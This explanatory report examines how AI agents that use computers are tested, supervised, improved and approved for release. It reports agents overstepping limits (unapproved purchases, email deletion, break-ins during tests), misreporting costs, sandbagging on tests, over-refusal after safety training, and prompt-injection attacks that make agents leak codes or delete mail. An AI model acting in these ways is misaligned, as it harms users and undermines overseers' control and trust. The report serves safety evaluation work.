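### Failures that became public

In early 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged the agent in to grocery services with saved payment cards. According to his column, republished by the NZ Herald, Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then bought a dozen on Instacart for $13.19 without asking him. A tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert.

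OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions as one of Operator's protections. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This acknowledgement makes the case unusually well documented, since most entries in public databases rest on one person's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records the purchase and the acknowledgement.

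A sandbox test could have caught this failure if the task was to find a product without buying it and the test account had a saved card. The grader would check whether the shop received an order and compare the agent's stated total with the real one. Rabanser and colleagues cite the purchase as an example of the gap between benchmarks and real use. Under their safety score, this run would be a violation if the rules required consent before buying. But one run per task might not be enough. If the agent skipped the confirmation in 1% of purchases, testers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

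The records of browser incidents in 2026 are less clear. In March, OECD's *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, reported that Comet had followed hidden instructions and leaked a user's one-time password. The AI-written summary doesn't identify the user, so the password may have belonged to a customer or to a researcher's test account. An August entry, OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), concerns a demonstration in which researchers hijacked a browser agent and made it send spam to WhatsApp contacts. The monitor classed this as an incident with actual harm. A count of the monitor's entries will therefore mix researchers' experiments with customers' losses.

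An attack test could have exposed both weaknesses. To test for the password weakness, testers would put a one-time code in a test inbox, hide instructions to the agent on a web page and check whether the code leaves the browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Perplexity had published research on countering prompt injection but no safety evaluations or outside tests of Comet. Perplexity may have run such tests privately.

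Other widely reported failures involve agents that may not have used a screen. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent started deleting emails without approval, and Yue had to run to the computer because she could not stop it by phone. The agent had followed the same routine correctly for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory.

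A sandbox test would have revealed the problem only if its inbox had been as big as a real one. Testers could give the agent the same rule with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 emails and record when it first breaks the rule. They should also test the stop button. In September, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an allegation that Claude Code had deleted a developer's files. At that speed, about 466 files a second, a user who took two seconds to react would have lost more than 900 files.

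### Do supervisors notice mistakes?

Some of these products rely on the user to catch the agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once: putting a pizza in a basket, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items when the basket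 contained two.

The second study showed people finished runs and asked whether the answer was right, using three ways of summarising what the agent had done.

| Summary shown | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

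Each format had different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart puts the process first, and people can miss a badly executed step when the listed steps all seem sensible.

For the third study, the researchers built an improved display around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display. A company that measured only review time or user confidence would have called the new design a success.

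Manipulative pages make supervision harder. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents, people, and people supervising agents on 16 kinds of deceptive design, such as pre-selected options. Supervised agents avoided more deceptive designs than agents working alone, but supervising narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. Someone watching the pump order might follow the agent's cursor to the "Pay" button and overlook the ticked box for the protection plan. The agents were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, and newer ones may fall for fewer of these designs.

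In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested two displays on 37 participants. One was a chat window beside the agent's screen, and the other, TaskVM, listed what the user wanted changed, what had to stay the same and what the applications currently showed. All participants watched replays of the same recorded runs, so differences in the agent's performance could not affect the result. Partway through a task, something unexpected happened, such as a colleague creating a conflicting record, and the participant had to step in.

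Participants using the chat window reported 70.8% confidence on average before answering three questions about the state of the task, but only 45.0% of them got all three right. With TaskVM, average confidence was 70.4%, and 57.1% of participants got all three right. The researchers call this gap between confidence and accuracy overconfidence, but that may depend on how participants understood the rating. Chat users answered 73.3% of the individual questions correctly, so their confidence was quite accurate if they were rating a typical answer rather than their chance of getting all three right.

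Participants trusted the agent more with TaskVM than with the chat window, rating their trust at 5.54 and 4.36 out of 7, but they were no better at intervening. With each display, 12 of the 35 scored interventions were correct when the participant stepped in, and 18 of 35 were correct by the end of the task. No participant succeeded with both displays. If success with one had been independent of success with the other, about nine of the 37 would have finished with correct results in both, and differences in skill should have raised that number. Something in the design, perhaps which task a person received with which display, may have largely determined who succeeded. The study is therefore better evidence of how the displays affected trust than of whether they helped people correct the agent.

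Studies of coding agents also found that people often miss defects and dangerous commands. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

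The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Still, the decline within a session suggests that people using a GUI agent that asks about every click will learn to approve without reading. Real Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

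### Agents that take real systems for a test

Agents might also behave differently in everyday use because they can tell, or think they can tell, whether a setting is real or simulated. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

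These incidents happened during security tasks, in which attacking a system was part of the job. They don't show that an agent ordering a pump would spend money carelessly if it mistook the shop for a replica. They also don't show how much the models' belief that the systems weren't real affected what they did. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same models on the same tasks after they had been told the systems were real.

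A GUI agent may be less careful than usual if it takes a bank page for a replica, because no one can lose money, and more careful if it suspects a safety test. A harm rate measured in a sandbox could therefore be too high or too low. OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer some test questions wrongly to avoid scoring too high, which shows that a model can adjust its behaviour to what it thinks a test is for.

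Testers could measure the effect by giving an agent the same task on the same pages and changing only the clues. One version would name the customer "Test User" at "123 Example Street", and the other would use an ordinary-looking name and address. If the agent did harm in 5% of runs in one version and 10% in the other, testers would need about 430 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading the agent's reasoning would help show whether it noticed the clues, although an agent can respond to a clue without mentioning it.

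An agent can also do worse in real use without any such belief. OpenClaw behaved well on the test inbox but failed on the real one, apparently because the amount of mail differed.

### Failures missing from the records

The number of failures that reach a public record depends on four things:

expected reports = N × f × d × r

N is the number of runs, f the share that fail, d the share of failures that someone notices, and r the share of noticed failures that enter a public record.

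Suppose people use an agent to shop 10 million times a year, and one run in 1,000 ends in an unauthorised purchase, for a total of 10,000. If card alerts help users notice 80% of these purchases, and one in 1,000 of those users reports it publicly, the databases will gain about eight reports. An agent used a million times, with an unauthorised purchase in one run in 100, would also produce about eight, so the reports alone can't show which agent is safer.

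Suppose the first agent leaks a home address just as often, but users notice only 5% of the leaks. The expected number of reports is 0.5, so a year could easily pass without any. In the public record, the agent would then appear to overspend sometimes but never leak addresses. The studies of supervision suggest that d is low for many kinds of error, even when people are looking for them.

Companies see failures that are never recorded in a database, but they choose what to publish. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of experimental agents more than 80 times and misled the public about its safety measures (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*). The claims are unproven and concern experimental agents rather than products, but if they are true, dozens of failures stayed out of the public record.

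Even a company's own figures may not show how often its agents cause harm across all sessions. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. The rates across all sessions also depend on how many were flagged in each mode. If the system had flagged 0.1% of all manual sessions and 0.3% of all automatic ones, Anthropic would have found such harm in about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 100,000 automatic ones, reversing the order. Users also choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

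A random sample of all sessions would avoid the first problem. If reviewers checked 3,000 randomly chosen runs of a shopping agent and found no serious harm, they could be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm visible in the logs was below about 0.1%. They would still miss any harm that became apparent only later, such as a pump that doesn't fit when it arrives.

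## Using test results to improve an agent

Suppose a test shows that a shopping agent bought an unwanted protection plan in 20% of its dishwasher-pump orders. The developer has to find out why, change something, and then check that the change worked and did no damage elsewhere.

### From a failed run to a fix

The developer starts with the trajectory of a failed run and looks for the earliest mistake, as Dong and colleagues did in their audit, because later errors often follow from it. The agent lost the user's money when it clicked "Pay", but it had gone wrong earlier, when it left the box for the plan ticked. Its reasoning may show that it noticed the box and accepted the plan because the total was under $40. Or the box may have been below the edge of the screenshot, so that the agent never saw it. The developer can then choose where to act:

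| Where | Possible change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Add "buy nothing except the pump" | Helps only if the user thinks of it |
| Harness | Scroll through the whole checkout page and compare the basket with the request | Takes time and extra model calls |
| Model training | Add examples of checkouts with pre-ticked extras | May change the agent's behaviour on other tasks |
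| Safeguards | Ask the user to approve every payment | Interrupts correct orders too |

A developer who changes the model and the safeguards together can't tell from a single result which one helped. Anthropic avoided this with its Chrome extension by testing each model alone and then with each version of the safeguards.

The retest should use cases that were not used to design the fix, such as shops that add a donation or a magazine subscription. If the fix cuts the rate of unwanted purchases from 20% to 5%, testers need about 75 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

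Finally, the developer checks ordinary orders, including some where the user does want the plan. This takes far more runs, because any drop in success is likely to be smaller. To detect a drop from 90% to 87% with the same confidence, the developer needs about 1,800 runs of each version. A developer who sees no change after running 75 ordinary orders has little evidence against a drop of that size.

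Agents can do some of this work themselves. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a system in which agents write practice tasks, analyse failed runs and propose the next round of training, while people supervise and revise the plans. The Alibaba team also ran 13 benchmarks of general ability to see whether the training had weakened the model's other skills. The trained model's general reasoning stayed about level with the base model's.

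### Catching a stuck agent

AndroidReality, the benchmark that disturbs phone tasks with pop-ups, lost taps and odd layouts, led to a fix in the harness. Liu and colleagues read the failed trajectories, found four patterns behind most of the failures, and added a check before each action. The agent's own model looks at the latest screenshot and recent actions and answers a question about each pattern. If it finds a problem, the harness starts a short recovery session for that problem alone, then returns control to the agent.

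| Pattern | Sign of trouble | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps tapping where a button used to be | Several identical steps in a row, or a repeated attempt that isn't working | Try a different target or route |
| A tap does nothing, but the agent carries on | The expected result of the last action isn't on the screen | Try another way to get that result |
| The agent gets drawn into a pop-up or advert | Something unrelated to the task covers the screen | Close or decline it without following its prompts |
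| The agent closes an interruption but loses track of the task | The current screen doesn't belong to the task | Return to the right screen and leave the rest to the main agent |

In one task, the agent had to use on-screen buttons to move an X across a grid. It kept tapping just beside the "Right" button until it ran out of steps. With the check switched on, three identical taps triggered a recovery session, which tried a different target, and the X reached its corner.

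Liu and colleagues tested the method on GUI-Owl-7B without retraining it. On the 116 disturbed tasks, failures fell from 60 to 50, so the success rate rose from 48% to 57%. On the undisturbed tasks, failures fell from 44 to 35, which suggests that the disturbances exposed weaknesses that also cause failures on a normal phone.

Some of the gain may be luck, because the agent attempted each task only once per condition. By McNemar's test, a net gain of ten tasks is significant only if at most 26 tasks changed result, for example if 18 improved and eight got worse. Liu and colleagues report only the net change. Their main results imply that the agent failed 42 of the undisturbed tasks without the check, rather than 44. They retested on the same tasks that had revealed the four patterns, so the method may help less on new ones.

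Advice drawn from earlier runs may not help every agent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that it helped GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 but at first made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less reliable.

The recovery rules could also cause harm that a success rate would not show. If a payment page is slow and the agent tries "another way to get that result", it may order two pumps.

### Asking the user

When a failure comes from an unclear request, the agent may only need to ask a question. In the OSWorld experiments, retries helped most when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong. The explanations were two to four sentences long and could identify a wrong value or file name, but the simulated user had instructions not to give step-by-step directions.

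These experiments show the value of a good answer, but they don't test whether an agent asks when it should. The simulated user spoke up after every failure, whereas a real agent has to detect that a request is unclear, preferably before it spends any money. Testers could measure this with pairs of tasks. In one, the shop sells both an original pump and a cheaper compatible one, so the agent should ask which the user wants. In the other, the shop sells only the original, so the agent should order it without asking.

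Alibaba's agent can ask for missing information or for approval before a payment. A developer could train it to ask more often, but would have to track its scores both on tasks where it should ask and on tasks where it shouldn't, since an agent that always asks would get a perfect score on the first kind.

### Training on attacks that once worked

A developer who finds a successful attack can add it to the agent's training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company did this for its browser agent. An automated attacker writes a hostile text, tests it on the agent in a simulator, and revises it based on the agent's response. In one attack it found, the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO instead.

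When OpenAI trains new versions of the agent, it prioritizes attacks that still work, and it uses the attacks to improve its safeguards. It released a version trained this way to all users of the browser. But it gave no success rates from before and after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) do report such rates in *AdvSim2Real*. They trained a small agent on a simulated web, in which another model predicts the page that follows each action. The agent first practised ordinary form-filling, mostly on tasks it could solve about half the time, because this kind of training learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts at the same task. An attacker then added one hostile notice per run, and was rewarded only when the agent failed a task that it had completed without the notice. In each round, the agent trained on ordinary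 tasks, new attacks and the attacks from earlier rounds. *CoER* (2026) also trains an agent against both current and past attackers, presumably so that it stays resistant to old attacks while learning to resist new ones.

The table shows how often Hashmi and colleagues' agent completed the user's task.

| | Before training | After ordinary practice | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
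| Attackers used in training | 48.1% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K3, an attacker not used in training | 23.0% | | 30.7% |

The Kimi-K3 row is the best evidence that the agent learned more than how to handle familiar attacks. However, about two-thirds of the gain against the training attackers came from ordinary practice, before the agent had trained on any attack, because an agent that is better at filling in forms will also complete more of them under attack.

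The completion rate under attack divided by the rate without an attack is a rough measure of resistance. Against Kimi-K3, this ratio rose from 31% to 38%, so the agent became more resistant, but it still failed most tasks under attack. All these results come from the simulator, and they don't measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to train a separate guard model, which inspects each page for planted instructions. An attacker had up to five attempts to get each text past the guard, and the successful texts went into the guard's next round of training. On unfamiliar sites, an attacker with ten attempts got past the final guards in about 3–6% of cases.

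### Training for safer conduct

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 2,199 successful ordinary runs, 460 runs in which an agent avoided a hazard and still finished the task, and 81 refusals. They created the hazards by adding a deceptive pop-up, a fake website, stray login details or planted instructions to ordinary tasks, always leaving a safe way to finish. A script checked for harm after every step, so a run counted as unsafe even if the agent later undid the damage.

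OSWorld measured the agent's ordinary ability, and OS-BLIND, the benchmark from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, measured its safety when harmless-looking instructions can lead to harm. Before training, the agent completed 41.8% of OSWorld tasks and avoided harm in 5.0% of OS-BLIND tasks. After training, the figures were 49.7% and 66.3%. Further training on ordinary tasks alone raised the OSWorld score to 54.2% and lowered the OS-BLIND score to 64.3%, so the agent kept nearly all of its safety gain.

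Kang and colleagues also trained versions on different mixtures of examples, with the same number of training steps for each:

| Training examples | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary runs and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary runs and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
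| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals account for most of the gain in safety. Kang and colleagues prefer the full mixture, which has the highest combined score. But it beats the version without examples of avoided hazards by only 0.3 points, which is too little to show that those examples helped.

OS-BLIND also counts a run as safe whether the agent found a safe route, refused or got lost, so the 64.3% doesn't show how often the agent remained useful in a risky situation.

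Training on repaired failures can improve both safety and task completion, at least for agents that call tools instead of using a screen. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), the attack success rate on email tasks fell from 84.0% to 56.2%, and the task completion rate rose from 11.8% to 37.6%.

### What a fix can cost

An agent or a guard can get better at a test without getting better at the real job. Cao and colleagues added text to hostile pages to persuade their guard that the pages were harmless. When the text appeared in both the page's code and the screenshot, a version of the guard that hadn't been trained on such text caught only 17% of the attacks on one benchmark, while the fully trained version caught all of them. A developer who had tested the first version only on ordinary attacks would have missed this weakness.

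Training can also teach an agent to exploit faults in the grader. If the task is to enter a formula and show the result to two decimal places, but the grader doesn't check the decimal places, training doesn't reward the agent for getting them right. Kang and colleagues therefore accepted a practice task only if its grader gave full marks to a correct result, none to the untouched file and less than full marks to nearly correct results.

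Safety training can also make an agent refuse requests needlessly. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested search agents on 300 prompts that tend to trigger unnecessary refusals. An agent trained with a reward for helpfulness as well as safety refused under 15% of them. Without the helpfulness reward, the refusal rate was more than twice as high.

External defences can be overcautious too. *MirrorGuard* compares four kinds of defence on harmless OSWorld tasks. With the GUI-Owl agent, the defences stopped between 7.7% and 53.9% of these tasks. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a defence works well, because one that recognises no dangers will never stop a harmless task.

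Even rare false alarms add up over a long task. Cao and colleagues' smaller guard raised false alarms on 0.26% of ordinary steps, compared with 13.1% for a rival guard that reduced task success by 7.9%. If false alarms were independent, the smaller guard would still raise at least one in 54% of 300-step tasks.

Constant requests for confirmation can make users less careful. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, paid testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session. A developer who responds to every failure by adding another confirmation prompt may therefore make the existing ones less effective.

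A fix for one problem can also worsen another. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, replacing the avoided hazards with extra refusals lowered OSWorld completion from 49.7% to 43.2% without improving safety. OSWorld has only about 360 tasks, so some of that drop may be due to chance. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can make an agent less safe, partly because scoring only whether it refuses or complies doesn't measure whether it stayed within its authority.

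Matched harmless tasks, like those in MobileSafetyBench and SEAM, can reveal these side effects. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) includes 23 such tasks in its test of a safety instruction. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) trains agents to stop when instructions conflict and, for the same reason, also scores them on tasks they can complete.

### Correlations and experiments

Comparisons between models can suggest what makes an agent safe, but they rarely prove it. Kang and colleagues list OSWorld and OS-BLIND scores for 11 models besides their own trained versions. The correlation between capability (OSWorld) and safety (OS-BLIND) is 0.38, but it falls to 0.08 without Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 62.9% of OSWorld tasks and avoided harm in 27.0% of OS-BLIND tasks. Claude also differs from the other models in its data and safety training, so its capability may not be the reason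 for its higher safety score.

In the training experiment, the 9-billion-parameter model became more capable but only slightly safer when trained on ordinary runs alone. Its OSWorld score rose by 7.2 points, while its OS-BLIND score rose by only 1.7.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, for instance if the new version has had more training. Kang and colleagues ruled that out for their mixtures by training on each one for the same number of steps. Their result may still not apply to a larger model that already refuses well, which might gain much less from another 81 refusals. Testing that would mean repeating the experiment on such a model with the same mixtures and two benchmarks.

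## Using test results to decide on deployment

Suppose a developer tests a shopping agent in 129 situations with hostile content, and the agent never obeys the attacker. The developer must then decide whether to let customers give the agent access to their accounts and payment cards. The test result supports allowing this only if several other claims are also true.

### From a score to a decision

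| Claim | For the shopping agent | What can make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get the system that the developer tested | Same model, harness, safeguards and permissions | An update, a changed setting, a new product |
| The tests resemble real use | Customers meet attacks like those in the test | A new kind of attack, or a fuller inbox |
| The grader is right | The agent really obeyed no attacker | A leak that the script doesn't look for |
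| There were enough runs | A harmful failure rate would have shown up | Too few runs, or runs that are nearly copies of each other |
| The remaining harm is tolerable | Customers gain more than they lose | A rare loss that nobody can repair |

A manager who was 90% sure of each claim, with independent doubts, would be only 59% sure of all five.

The system customers use often differs from the one tested. Pan and colleagues argue that results support a reliability claim only for the exact configuration tested. A developer who changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow should therefore record the change and retest whatever it affects. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the agent could not download files, run code in the browser or open other apps. In August 2026, OpenAI closed Atlas and moved its users to ChatGPT's desktop app and Chrome extension. Tests of the old agent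 can't show whether the new products are reliable at anything they allow beyond those limits.

Chen and colleagues point out that the same model can be acceptable in one deployment and much riskier in another, depending on the tools, sessions and permissions it receives. An agent that behaved well with an empty test account can do far more damage when it has access to ten years of someone's email.

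Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real work. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had two models continue them while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%) and 34 by GPT-6 Astra (0.063%). The difference is too large to be chance. But OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, and the company says the result doesn't directly measure safety in external use.

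The models may also have noticed that they were in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from a mixture of models. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the share was 41–51%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

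### No failures in 129 trials

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent completes 129 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is 2.3%. If the true rate were any higher, 129 runs without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

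Other industries aim for much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite a standard for industrial safety systems whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a shopping agent meets the industrial limit would take about 300,000 runs with no dangerous failures.

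The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Counting these as 1,290 trials would give a bound of 0.23%, but an agent that resists one attempt in an environment will probably resist a similar one, so 129 is the safer count. Even then, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and repeating the same attacks would not change that.

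Companies don't always attach this caution to their headline figures. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI tells customers they can delegate with greater confidence. It cites a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In the system card, OpenAI adds that this test involved two planted services in unusually hard hacking exercises, and that a rate of zero doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

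### The release of Claude in Chrome

Anthropic took a year to move its browser extension from a small pilot to general release, and published attack success rates during that time.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) announced a trial that August with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email supposedly from the user's employer said to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. On a small extra set of attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic asked for testers without sensitive or safety-critical setups and said it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release,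 but didn't name a figure.

In November, Anthropic reported results for an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The company wrote that even 1% was a "meaningful risk", but it drew on the results in deciding to open the extension to all Max subscribers. In December it extended access to every paid plan.

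By August 2026, no attack in that test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic retired the test and switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers (people hired to find weaknesses). The general release that month let Claude act without needing approval for each step.

| Date | Users | Model | Attack success without safeguards | With safeguards |
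|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, first test | 1,000 Max subscribers | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | All Max subscribers | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026, red-teamers' attacks | All paid plans | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with November 2025 safeguards |
| August 2026, red-teamers' attacks | All paid plans | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with all current safeguards |

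With all current safeguards, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had a rate of 0%, and Fable 5 had a rate of 0.3%. Staff checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all to be low severity.

The two results for Opus 4.5 show the danger of relying on a fixed test. When Anthropic gave every paying customer access in December 2025, its latest published attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with safeguards was 1.4%. Stronger attacks later succeeded 16.7% of the time, about 12 times as often, against the same model with the best safeguards of that period. The safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the old test but only about one in 20 in the new one, evidently because they had learned to recognise familiar attacks.

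Part of the gap may have other causes. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning in the new test and without it in the old one, and extended reasoning made the later Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser. The company also switched to a more capable grader, and people reviewed the attacks it counted as successful. Their review removes false successes but can't reveal successes the grader missed.

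The improvement since then looks real, because Anthropic ran old and new models against the same attacks. With each model using the safeguards of its time, the rate fell from 16.7% to between 0% and 0.3%. The attacks changed twice over the course of the table, so its rates can't be read as a steady fall from 23.6% to zero. The rates also count only attacks that reached the model.

Anthropic chose the attacks, ran the tests and decided when to retire them, and it earns money from the product. It published the 16.7% figure, which reflects badly on an extension it had already released but makes the new version look better. Outsiders may still look for different weaknesses. A month before the general release, *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that security researchers had found a way to push Claude into tasks involving a user's Gmail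 and calendar, and had alerted Anthropic several times. The attack came through other browser extensions, which tests with hostile web pages don't cover.

### How many people a given rate would harm

To estimate the number of victims from these rates, suppose one task in 1,000 brings the agent to a hostile page, so that a million tasks include 1,000 exposures. At 3.8%, the rate for Opus 5 without extra safeguards, 38 attacks would succeed. At 0.3%, the rate for Fable 5 with all safeguards, three would. A rate of 2.3%, the highest plausible rate after 129 trials with no successful attacks, would mean 23 successes, and the older product's 16.7% would mean 167. These totals scale with the assumed frequency of hostile pages, which won't stay fixed because attackers have more reason to plant them as more people give agents access to their money.

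Whether 38 successful attacks are tolerable depends on what the attackers get. If each attack costs the victim $2,000 on average, the total is $76,000, or 7.6 cents per task, and an agent that saves a few minutes each time is probably worth it for the average user. At three attacks, the cost is 0.6 cents per task. But a low average doesn't help someone who has lost their savings, and a refund can't make a leaked medical record private again. Some victims may not have chosen to use an agent, such as people whose messages are in a user's inbox. A company can reasonably accept a higher rate of altered shopping baskets than of leaked mail, so it needs a separate rate for each.

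### What OpenAI and Google published

When OpenAI released Operator, its first GUI agent, in January 2025, it reported the agent's ordinary mistakes in unusual detail. OpenAI had given the agent, without safeguards, 100 tasks like those it expected from users, and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated medication reminder and a wrong food order. Because the test had only 100 tasks, the true rate of such errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, rather than the 5% observed.

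OpenAI published both internal and outside prompt injection results for Astra. It had dropped two older tests because recent models nearly always passed them, as Anthropic did with its own. In the internal test, which uses an automated attacker of the kind OpenAI also trains against, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. In an outside test with 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. At 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The two tests cover different scenarios, but the comparison suggests that the internal figure alone would have understated the risk.

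A buyer can't compare Astra's 8.5% with the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5, because the Opus 5 figure comes from an earlier Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks. The larger set used for Astra seems harder, since Sol's rate was 27.0% on it and 20.0% on the earlier one.

Google has disclosed less. It had published no attack success rates for its Gemini 3 models by late May 2026, so buyers could check which actions auto browse asks them to approve, but not how often attacks on it succeed.

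### Limits on sites and accounts

A company that isn't confident enough to release an agent without restrictions can still release it with some, such as a list of approved sites, to reduce how often it meets an attack. If the list kept out 90% of hostile pages, the 1,000 exposures would fall to 100, and at a 3.8% success rate about four attacks would succeed instead of 38. The benefit is smaller when an approved site shows text from strangers, as webmail and shops with customer reviews do.

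Anthropic blocked financial sites altogether in the 2025 pilot. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension now asks for permission before opening them and still blocks adult and piracy sites. Administrators can restrict it to approved sites. The extension is off by default for organisations that have switched on protections for US health data.

Other limits reduce what a successful attack can reach. OpenAI gave Atlas a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a separate browser that keeps the user's tabs and logins out of the agent's reach. An agent in either setup could find the dishwasher pump and compare prices. The user would then log in or pay, which takes a minute and removes the largest risk.

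### Confirmation before irreversible actions

An agent can also ask the user to confirm before it pays, sends or deletes something. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, users must catch about 98% of the mistakes it shows them to prevent 90% of the harm. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, confirmations would prevent about 13% of the harm. People who are spending their own money should do better than those testers, but 98% seems too much to expect. In the remaining 8% of cases, the agent acts without asking, as the one that bought eggs did.

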